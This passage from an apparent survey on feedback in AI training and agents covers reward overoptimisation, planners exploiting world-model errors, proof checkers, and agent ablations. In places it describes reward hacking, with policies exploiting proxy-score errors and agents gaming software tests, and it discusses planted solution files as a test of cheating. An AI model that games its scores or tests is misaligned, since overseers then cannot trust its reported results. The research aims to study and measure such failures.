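The problem also affects some newer training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), that skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)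 finds the same pattern in reward-model training, in DPO and in systems that only select among finished answers.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model much like the 100 plans. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons, a fraction *p* of all answers are relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. Then

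gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term limits how selective the policy can be, since picking the best of *n* answers takes a divergence of roughly log *n*. The other term reflects the limited amount of comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, carry no information about any others, so the policy can at best pick the best relevant answer among them. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), there is no data to guide further optimisation.

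Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling only a little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Real reward models generalise from the answers they were trained on to similar ones. The theory represents this only crudely, through *p*, so Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on the labels. On 128 new prompts, each proxy then selected among up to 8,192 answers.

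The best gold score each proxy reached rose in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference between the two fits was clear only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was looser. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted finished answers rather than training a policy. Their labels came from a model, so their results do not show whether the rule holds for human preferences.

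### Errors in a learned model of the environment

A planner with the right objective can still choose bad actions if it mispredicts their results. Suppose a robot has to move a cup to the far side of a table, and its software has learned from thousands of pushes near the middle. The software has no data on the table's edge, so it may predict that a cup pushed past the corner slides on through the air and arrives sooner. This error doesn't matter if the planner compares only a few ordinary pushes, but if it searches thousands, the push past the corner gets the best score because of the false prediction. A policy trained entirely on predicted results can learn the same mistake. Policies can also learn to exploit errors in hand-built robot simulators.

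The most direct remedy is to collect new data. The robot carries out the push, the cup falls, and the developers add the result to the training data. As in DAgger, the reasoning is that the model most needs data from the states the current policy reaches. Collecting it takes time and sometimes breaks a cup, and each new policy may expose a different error.

Developers can also keep the imagined rollouts short. A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each step starts from the previous predicted state. Errors compound along the chain, much as a cloned policy's mistakes do. Many short rollouts, each starting from a state the system recorded, are therefore safer than a few long ones. However, a short rollout may end before a slow consequence appears, so the system needs an estimate of what happens afterwards.

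A third method penalises uncertainty. Developers train several models on the same data and lower an action's score when their predictions disagree. If three models score one push at 9, 10 and 11 and another at 2, 17 and 20, the second push has the higher average, 13 against 10. Subtracting the gap between the highest and lowest predictions leaves the first push with 8 and the second with −5, so the first now ranks higher. The penalty fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is quite possible where their shared data have gaps. A large penalty also keeps the policy close to the actions already in the data, so it may never discover better ones.

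### When planning in a learned model works

Learned models can be useful despite these errors. In the video game Minecraft, where a player needs a long series of tools to reach a diamond, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an agent, Dreamer, that learns a model of the game as it plays. Dreamer found diamonds without any human examples, but it needed up to 100 million steps in the game. Its successor, Dreamer 4, practised only inside a model learned from recorded play. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without interacting with the game during training. It also did better than agents trained by behaviour cloning. The recordings were feedback from the game, so Dreamer 4 shows that a policy can learn a long task without fresh feedback if past feedback covers the task well enough.

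*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with robots. Its system takes a camera image and several candidate movements, then predicts the video each movement would produce, in the internal format of an existing model that matches videos to text. That model scores how well each predicted video fits the instruction, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring movement. On a real arm, with unfamiliar objects and camera angles, the system completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks, compared with 52 for a planner built from separate modules for recognising objects and planning movements.

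In simulated tests, Li and colleagues separated errors in the prediction from errors in the score. The system chose among 12 movements, replanned every 20 steps, and completed 87% of 288 tasks with new pictures and instructions. A version that made no prediction completed 9%. Replacing the predictions with the true future raised success only to 93%, so prediction errors had lowered it by 6 percentage points. But when they kept the true future and scored it with a smaller model of the same family, success fell to 33%. The system then had the exact result of each movement but still chose badly, because the scores didn't identify which result matched the instruction.

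Ten vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements, averaged 22% on the same tasks after training on the same demonstrations. They could perform the movements but often chose the wrong object or destination. On these tasks, planning in a learned model clearly did better than policies that reacted to the camera without planning.

The planner's search was limited in these tests. The 12 candidates were all movements from earlier demonstrations, and on the real arm separate programs proposed feasible grasps and paths. When the planner searched freely over gripper positions to push a cube, it succeeded in 51% of trials, moving the right cube at least 3 cm without disturbing the others. A wider search gives model errors more chance to affect which action the planner chooses, but pushing is also harder to predict than picking up, and Li and colleagues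 did not test the two causes separately.

### Exact checkers

In chess or Go, the rules determine the position after each move and who wins. A program's estimate of an unfinished position may be wrong, and search can exploit that error, but the result of a finished game is exact. A program can therefore train on millions of games against itself without finding a way to win that the rules don't allow.

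Formal proof is a similar case. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a proof so that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. If an AI model tries a million false arguments, the kernel rejects them all, wasting only computing time. If a reward model instead scored the same arguments by how convincing they seemed, a long search would tend to find convincing false ones.

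On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several independent checkers accepted it, including two whose developers supply a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false one. The checkers ran only on the exported proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

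The communities also had to establish that the code proved the right theorem. A kernel checks that a proof is valid for a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement, name it after the Riemann hypothesis and prove something else. Here, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

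Another proof shows how a mismatch can get past an exact checker. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's. Lean's kernel had certified the code, but that didn't establish that the paper's solution was correct.

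Few tasks have a checker this good. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes fixed-rule rewards as simpler and usually more stable than learned reward models, but usually tied to one type of task. No rule defines a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen. Software tests fall in between, because a computer runs them exactly but they cover only some of what a program should do, and agents can learn to game them.

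### Error and search strength

The risk of optimising a score depends on how wrong the score can be and how hard the system searches. Whether the score comes from a computation or from the real world matters less than it may seem. A Lean kernel checks proofs without any data from the physical world, yet a system can search for proofs against it without limit. A reward model with small errors can be safe for ranking a dozen answers but fail when it has to rank ten thousand.

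Real trials can mislead in the same way. Suppose an engineer runs 100 robot policies once each and keeps the one with the best result. If luck in a single trial varies as much as the policies' true quality, the numbers are the same as in the example of the 100 plans: the winner will score about 3.5, but its true quality will be about 1.8. To measure that quality, the engineer has to run the policy again and leave the winning trial out of the average.

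## Controlled experiments: giving and withholding feedback

The most direct way to measure what feedback contributes is to run the same system with and without it, changing nothing else. Researchers call this an ablation. If the comparison is fair, feedback caused any difference in the results for that setup. The effect may be larger or smaller with another model or task, or in an environment that changes on its own.

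### The agent loop

Most of these experiments involve a language model that acts in a loop:

1. A program gives the model the task, a list of the tools or robot skills it can call and, often, a few worked examples.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and names an action, such as a search or a command to run.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program adds the result to the text, for example a web page, an error message or a note that a grasp failed.
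5. The program calls the model again with the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

The model's parameters stay fixed, so everything it learns about the environment has to be in the text. Without step 4, the model would be working open-loop, no matter how many actions it took.

The loop developed in three systems from 2022. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model alternate between "thoughts" and actions. A thought only adds to the text the model uses for its next step, without changing the environment or returning an observation. To answer factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

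*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) tested SayCan on a kitchen robot. SayCan chooses from a fixed list of skills. A language model scores how useful each skill would be as the next step. A value function, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates from the current camera image how likely each skill is to succeed. The system multiplies the two numbers and executes the skill with the highest product. It then adds that skill's name to the language model's prompt and repeats until "done" scores highest.

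Suppose a user asks for an apple, and the language model scores "pick up the apple" at 0.6 and "find an apple" at 0.3. If no apple is in view, the value function might give picking one up a 5% chance of success and finding one a 90% chance. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first. SayCan therefore uses fresh observations, but its language model receives no information about whether a skill worked. If the robot drops the apple, the model's prompt still lists the apple as picked up.

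*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) filled this gap by reporting in the planner's text whether the last skill had succeeded, which objects were visible and, in some tests, how a person had answered the planner's questions.

### The first ablations

Huang and colleagues tested these reports on a real robot arm with two tasks, finishing a stack of three blocks and sorting food from condiments. They ran each version ten times per task and added random errors to the arm's movements so that some grasps would fail.

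| Information given to the planner | Success |
|---|---|
| List of objects at the start only | 20% |
| Updated list of objects | 45% |
| Reports of success or failure | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

Updated lists revealed objects initially hidden by other objects, and the planner used success reports to decide when to retry a failed grasp. In the kitchen, people interfered with the robot in some trials. Over 120 trials, success rose from 31% with SayCan to 60% with a version that received both kinds of report. The difference was largest under interference. On tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, SayCan never succeeded when people interfered, while the version with both reports succeeded 75% of the time. However, a person supplied the object reports in the kitchen, so these results don't show how well the system would do with automatic object recognition.

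A report on whether the latest action succeeded can also miss damage to earlier work. In a simulated task, the robot had to stack all the blocks, and it sometimes knocked the tower over. It completed the task in 10% of trials when the planner received these reports and in 26% when the planner instead received a list of the subgoals achieved so far.

ReAct's best-known result measures the value of reasoning, not feedback. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the full method completed 71% of tasks with its best prompt, compared with 45% for a version that acted without writing thoughts. Both versions received every observation. To measure the value of feedback, Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with a version that reasoned without searching. ReAct was better at checking factual claims (60.9% correct against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia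 pages (27.4% against 29.4%).

They then reviewed 200 answers to the multi-page questions by hand. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, and another 47% were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same steps. The best score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, taking a majority vote among 21 answers that the model reasoned out without searching.

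*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success on tasks such as ALFWorld mainly to the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt the method. A component can therefore look important in an ablation when its effect depends heavily on something that every version shares.

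### Replanning in a world that stays still

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) compared open-loop and closed-loop planning more systematically. It tested three vision-language models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Maverick, on four simulated tasks with 50 random starting positions each. The robot had to put objects into a basket or onto a plate in an order that followed certain rules, such as placing the blue box only after the red and brown ones. Objects moved only when the robot moved them. The model wrote the plan, including the coordinates for each object, and a separate program worked out the arm's movements and rejected any that would cause a collision.

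The open-loop planner wrote one plan. The simplest closed-loop planner started from the same plan but could replan once if an action failed. It put all the objects in place more often than the open-loop planner in all 12 combinations of model and task, by an average of 21.7 percentage points, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Feedback helped even though nothing unexpected happened in the environment, because the models' plans contained mistakes.

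Replanning helped much less with the ordering rules. With GPT-4.1-mini on one sorting task, it raised the share of trials with every object in place from 69% to 96%, but the share that also obeyed the rules only rose from 8% to 9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the planner having only one chance to replan. The type of feedback probably mattered too. The planner could detect a bad position from a rejected movement, but it received no signal when it broke an ordering rule.

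They also varied how often the planner replanned and what information it received. The table averages their published rates over the 12 combinations.

| Planner | All objects placed | All placed and rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 42% | 25% |
| Replans only after a failure | 64% | 40% |
| Also replans halfway through the task | 72% | 50% |
| Also replans every two actions | 73% | 55% |
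| Halfway, without the previous plan and its results | 46% | 26% |
| Every two actions, without the previous plan and its results | 46% | 32% |

The last two rows suggest that closed-loop planners don't do better only because they get more attempts. Planners that got the extra attempts and saw where the objects currently were, but not the previous plan or which of its actions had failed, did little better on average than the open-loop planner. Supplying that history raised the completion rate, rules included, in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28.2 points in those 21 and about 24 points across all 24. Thirteen of the gains were significant, and none of the other three comparisons showed a significant loss.

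Planners that received the history introduced fewer new rule violations, but they were less likely to correct the ones already in the plan, probably because they tended to keep what they had written.

Replanning every two actions gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of these results were significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that replanning frequency makes little difference if the planner receives its history. The averages suggest some benefit, though, and with 50 trials per planner, only differences of roughly 20 points or more are clearly more than chance. More frequent replanning can also spoil a good plan. On the simplest task, Llama-4-Maverick completed 80% of trials when it replanned only after failures and 31% when it replanned every two actions.

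The experiment used only environments that don't change, because changing ones would favour frequent replanning. Its results on replanning frequency therefore shouldn't guide the design of a robot that works around people.

### Reading back the result of a script

Chip designers write short scripts to control their design software. Even a well-written script can fail, because its effect depends on the current contents of the design database. In *Run, Read Back, Refine*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 449 scripting tasks across four commercial programs. A script passed if it ran without errors and its result satisfied a set of checks. The agent could search the software's documentation and run code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software. The team ran every version five times with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

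| What the agent could use | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 19.7% |
| Documentation, no execution | 68.6% |
| Execution, no documentation | 66.2% |
| Both, but execution returns nothing | 68.8% |
| Both, and execution returns pass or fail | 71.9% |
| Both, and execution returns full results | 76.5% |

The full system beat the model without tools by 56.8 percentage points, and documentation without any execution accounted for 48.9 of them. When the agent had both tools and only the returned information changed, seeing full results instead of none raised its pass rate by 7.7 points. Running code without seeing the results made almost no difference, since the agent passed 68.8% of tasks that way and 68.6% without running any code.

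But in the third row, execution without documentation also raised the score by 46.5 points. Part of the reason is that the agent used the sandbox to look up what the documentation would have told it. On Empyrean Aether, one of the four programs, it ran commands that list functions or print their descriptions in 49% of attempts when it had the documentation and in 87% when it didn't. Because the two sources overlap, execution added only 7.9 points when the agent already had the documentation. The documentation also contained some past feedback, since another agent had run trial scripts before the tests and added notes on how the functions behaved. Without these notes, the full system's score fell by 3.6 points.

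A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it added only 3.1 points, an effect that Liu and colleagues treat as secondary because its size is uncertain. The agent averaged 43 tool calls per task with only pass/fail results, compared with 26 when it saw the full results, because a bare failure didn't show it what to change. The full results included error messages, printed output, the state of the design and the outcome of each check. If those checks also determined the score, part of the gain from the full results came from seeing how the script would be marked.

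Feedback was much less useful when it arrived late. When each run on Aether returned the results of the previous run, the agent passed 73.0% of tasks, compared with 73.4% with no results and 82.5% with current results. When Liu and colleagues limited the number of runs, the agent passed 63.8% with one run, 69.1% with three and 77.7% with ten. Tight limits left some attempts unfinished and seem to have done some harm themselves, because an agent with one run did worse than an agent with no sandbox, which passed 71.1%.

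The software's error messages probably mattered too. The agent passed 59.1% of tasks in SKILL, the scripting language of Cadence Virtuoso, although these tasks matched the Aether ones in function. Only 0.2% of SKILL's error logs gave a line number, compared with 88.6% of Aether's. SKILL attempts that ran out of time had typically run code 23 times, while successful ones ran it four times. This comparison is weaker evidence than an ablation, since the model may also have known less about SKILL.

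With all tools available, six models scored between 53.2% and 76.5%. This range of 23.3 points is three times the effect of reading back results. Liu and colleagues tested the read-back versions with only one model, so it isn't clear whether a stronger model would need the results less or make better use of them.

### Fixed and adaptive instructions

A vision-language-action model reacts to its camera input, but its instruction usually stays the same for the whole task. Two instructions with the same meaning may produce very different movements. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a second model to rewrite the instruction during the task based on the scene, leaving the robot's own model unchanged. To create training data, they tried many sequences of instructions in the environment and kept those that raised the success rate most.

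In simulation, the adaptive instructions succeeded in 75.0% of trials, compared with 71.3% for a single improved, fixed instruction, with standard errors of about half a percentage point. A second adaptive version, whose training search varied each instruction separately instead of rewriting whole sequences, succeeded in only 70.4%. Adapting to the scene therefore helped only when the training search had found good sequences to imitate.

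All three versions could also use the user's original wording when a predictor predicted that changing it would not help, and they did so in 43% to 46% of trials. Without this option, the best version's success rate fell from 75.0% to 70.9%, a drop about as large as the gain from adaptive instructions.

A demonstration on a real robot arm shows the advantage of adaptive instructions. After the robot had put a green block in the blue bin, a person took it out again. With the original instruction, the robot picked up the block and dropped it in the orange bin. With adaptive instructions, it received the new command "Put the green block in the blue bin" and recovered.

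### Correction without outside information

A model can also review its own answer without new outside information. If this worked as well as running a test or looking something up, environmental feedback would matter much less.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and try again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped once they matched.

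| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Stops when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, scores fell because the models could not reliably tell whether they had been right. In school mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its answers and, among the rest, spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Using the key prevented the models from spoiling correct answers, but it also allowed scores to improve without any insight. On the common-sense questions, which have five options, a model that learns only that its first choice is wrong and then tries two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time.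 For GPT-3.5, this alone would raise the score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it achieved with the key.

Huang and colleagues also compared methods that generated the same number of answers. Several copies of GPT-3.5 debated mathematics problems, producing nine answers in total for each problem, and answered 83.0% correctly. A majority vote among nine independent answers was correct 88.2% of the time. A fair test of self-correction should therefore compare it with other methods that use the same amount of computation.

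More recent results depend on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found the largest gains on satisfiability problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. When the models reviewed their answers once, Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. The models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of these problems, compared with up to 13% on the other reasoning tests.

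Here the problem statement contained all the information required to check an answer, so the models did not need outside feedback. The same pattern held more loosely across about 23 types of reasoning task, with larger gains where answers were easier to verify.

 Two other language models had rated how easy each type was to verify, so this evidence is indirect.

A review can also lower scores when nothing marks an answer as right or wrong. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to a set of target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. The other four models improved slightly. Stav and colleagues compared one attempt with an attempt plus a review and did not test a majority vote, so some of the gains may come from the extra computing rather than the review itself.

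Outside information is of little use if the model can't apply it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on mathematics and logic questions. When a model got a question wrong, it received its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote itself a hint that could not include the answer. It then tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. The models retried only questions they had failed, so their scores could not fall, and part of the gain may come from having a second try rather than from the hint.

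## Controlled experiments: false, ignored and misused feedback

Accurate feedback usually helped the agents in the experiments described so far. But an agent can also receive false feedback or ignore accurate feedback. An agent receives an observation when the observation enters the model's input text. It uses the observation only if a different one would have changed what it did next. Researchers can see what the agent received in a log of the run, but they have to change the observation and compare the results to find out what it used.

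### False feedback

The cart with a poor position sensor ended up further out than a cart with no sensor because it relied fully on every reading. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents have a similar weakness. Their agent worked like ReAct, but searched a small Wikipedia-like collection and had at most eight steps. They kept the prompt, tools and model settings fixed and varied what the search returned: the evidence the agent had asked for, a paragraph about something else, or no evidence at all, in which case the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

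HotpotQA questions combine facts from several pages. Their rows in the table show F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct one. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers. In FEVER, the agent judges factual claims, and in GSM8K it solves school mathematics problems with a calculator.

| Test and model | True feedback | None | False feedback |
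|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, false feedback was worse than none. GPT-4o scored 52.7 on HotpotQA without evidence, but its score fell nearly to zero when the evidence was wrong. The false calculator shifted whole-number results by about 10% and repeated the same error if the agent entered the same calculation again. For example, it might return 198 for 12 × 15 every time. Qwen2.5-7B solved about half the problems without a working calculator, but only 14% with the false one.

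False beliefs alone cannot explain how low some of these scores are. FEVER has at most three verdicts, so random guesses would be right at least a third of the time. On HotpotQA with false evidence, GPT-4o used 7.8 of its eight steps on average, so many runs may have ended with the agent still searching rather than giving a wrong answer it believed.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the evidence given to Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. A better search tool raised the score with true evidence to 54.9, but the score with false evidence stayed at 4.8. With wrong pages on related subjects, which are closer to a real search engine's errors, the score was 9.5. When only the first search returned a wrong page and later searches worked properly, the agent scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored with true evidence throughout. This recovery is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which corrupting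 only the first search result accounted for a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o mostly withstood it.

Simple repairs did little. A warning that the tools might be unreliable helped slightly. Another repair repeated each query and accepted a result only if the answers were consistent enough. With heavy corruption, this check rejected nearly all the false evidence that Qwen2.5-7B received, but the model's score improved only modestly, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the check. An agent that rejects all its evidence has to rely on the model's own knowledge, and Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 points that way. Repeating a query also can't detect a tool that makes the same error every time, like the false calculator.

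Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it hedged more in its first step. A simple statistical model could often predict failure from the first tool call, using features such as the overlap between the words in the query and the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor did no better than guessing when later searches returned true evidence.

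The experiment used 2024 models, and every observation in the main comparison was false. Real tools more often return a mix of good and bad results, which is closer to the condition in which the agent mostly recovered.

### Ignored feedback

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite failure by planting a complete solution where the agent was working. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was a script called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday chores through simulated email, calendar and other apps, it was an extra command whose help text said it returned the complete solution to the task.

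The experiment ran three models ten times on each task. For each run, it recorded whether the solution appeared in the agent's text and whether the agent then issued any command that referred to the solution.

| Test | Solution appeared | Agent opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

With gpt-oss-120b, the AppWorld help text appeared in 97.5% of runs, but the agent called the command in only 0.5%. Its success rate was 43.1%, compared with 40.5% when there was no solution to find. In the other two tests, a solution could count as having appeared if only its file name showed up in a directory listing, but a more explicit name didn't help. On SWE-Bench Verified, agents opened a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs, and one with an instruction to read it first in its name in 7.0%.

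Agents used the planted solution more often when they reasoned more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Instructions to explore the environment and investigate every file raised the rate from 23% to 37%. The same instructions raised success on the original tasks, where nothing was planted, from 40.0% to 44.5%, which suggests that agents had been missing other useful information too.

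Engländer and colleagues argue that the settings that make agents more curious also make them perform better, but one of their own results shows that an agent can get better at its task while paying less attention to things it wasn't looking for. When they gave agents a dedicated file-editing tool on SWE-Bench Verified, success rose while use of the planted solution fell. With gpt-oss-120b in one of the two agent programs they tested, success on the unmodified tasks rose from 5.8% to 50.8%, while use of the solution in the modified version fell from 16.0% to 8.4%.

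### Inattention or restraint?

Opening a file of answers isn't obviously right. A student who finds the answer key before an exam ought to leave it alone, and running an unexplained script is a security risk. Developers who want to prevent reward hacking might count a low rate of use as a success. The experiment measures a failure to use feedback only if the agents overlooked the solution or missed its relevance, rather than choosing not to use it.

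To test this, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7, one of the three models, to judge what the agents wrote in the three turns after each appearance of the solution. They included only gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 runs in which the agent never interacted with the solution. The judge found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. On SWE-Bench Verified, the agents' reasoning did not mention the solution in at least 96.8% of cases, so inattention is the natural explanation there.

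The evidence is weaker for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. Its reasoning did not mention the solution in 50.0% of cases, but in another 44.6% it mentioned the solution and moved on without planning to open it. The judge had no separate category for an agent that thought using the answer would be cheating. A model may also decline to use an answer and not write down why.

Another test showed that the agents could use the solution. Use by gpt-oss-120b rose from 37% to 53% when a message, sent as the file first appeared, prompted it to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant. Use rose to 95% when the task included an instruction to find and run the file. But that instruction also gave permission to run the file, so use would also have risen if the agent had been holding back.

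Inattention is probably the main explanation, but the design can't rule out restraint. Researchers could better distinguish the two by planting information that nobody would hesitate to use, such as a note that a file format has changed.

Engländer and colleagues find that agents use the environment to fetch information they expect, but often don't respond to feedback they weren't looking for. Their conclusion that current agents operate as open-loop sequence generators therefore goes too far.

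### Feedback that causes repetition

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that an error message in the agent's text after a failed tool call made the model more likely to try the same call again, when it should have made this less likely. The finding comes from six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

The main experiment used a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan introduced a typical mistake into a correct tool call, such as leaving out a required argument, then calculated how likely each model was to write this faulty call before and after the text recorded that it had failed. Among four candidate calls (the faulty one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the faulty call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. It reached 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B. If the models always chose the most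 probable next word, they would write exactly the failed call in 19% of cases after the failure was recorded, and in none before.

There are two possible reasons. Language models tend to copy text they have just read, so the presence of the call could make it more likely whatever the result. Or the models could be misreading the error message. Gumaan separated these by replacing the error with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. If *p* is the probability that the model writes the faulty call, then

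copying effect = log p(after the call and a neutral reply) − log p(before the call)

effect of the error = log p(after the call and the error) − log p(after the call and a neutral reply).

The two add up to the total change, which averaged 17.4 across the six models. Copying accounted for 14.5 of this, or 83%. The total is about 1 per token (a word or part of a word), which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8.

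The error message itself made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. The correct call also became more likely after a failure, since it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its log probability rose by only 4.3. In a second environment, where models repaired Python programs, real error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but this effect was much weaker than their tendency to copy it.

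These results suggest that rewording the error won't help much, and Gumaan confirmed this. Neither a detailed error that named the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Repetition became more likely when the error message quoted the failed call again, or when the same call failed a second time. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed most of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the description.

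Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, with up to six steps per task. "Exact repeats" are failed actions identical to one that had already failed in the same run.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
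| Delete the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keep both, but block the model from writing the call again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replace the call and block it | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the record of the failure was the worst option. The model always wrote its most probable next word, so when the program restored the text from before the failure, the model produced the same call again. Random sampling would weaken this effect. Gumaan concludes that the text after a failure must differ from the text before it without including the failed call.

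Blocking repeated calls stopped the loops, but the model didn't solve more tasks. In one run, it made the same faulty call to save a file five times in a row. With the block in place, it added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument and still failed. The instruction not to repeat raised success by four tasks out of 24, but its effect on repetition was within the range of chance, so it's unclear why it helped.

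Within each family of models, the larger ones showed a weaker effect. Gumaan fitted a trend that reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters but advises against relying on it, because leaving out a single model can move that point to as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion.

### Loops in larger models

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found repetition in much larger models. They counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a tool call with the same arguments and got the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could read its full history. When the program replaced older steps with a summary to save space, the figure rose to 57.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less. With summaries, it failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't.

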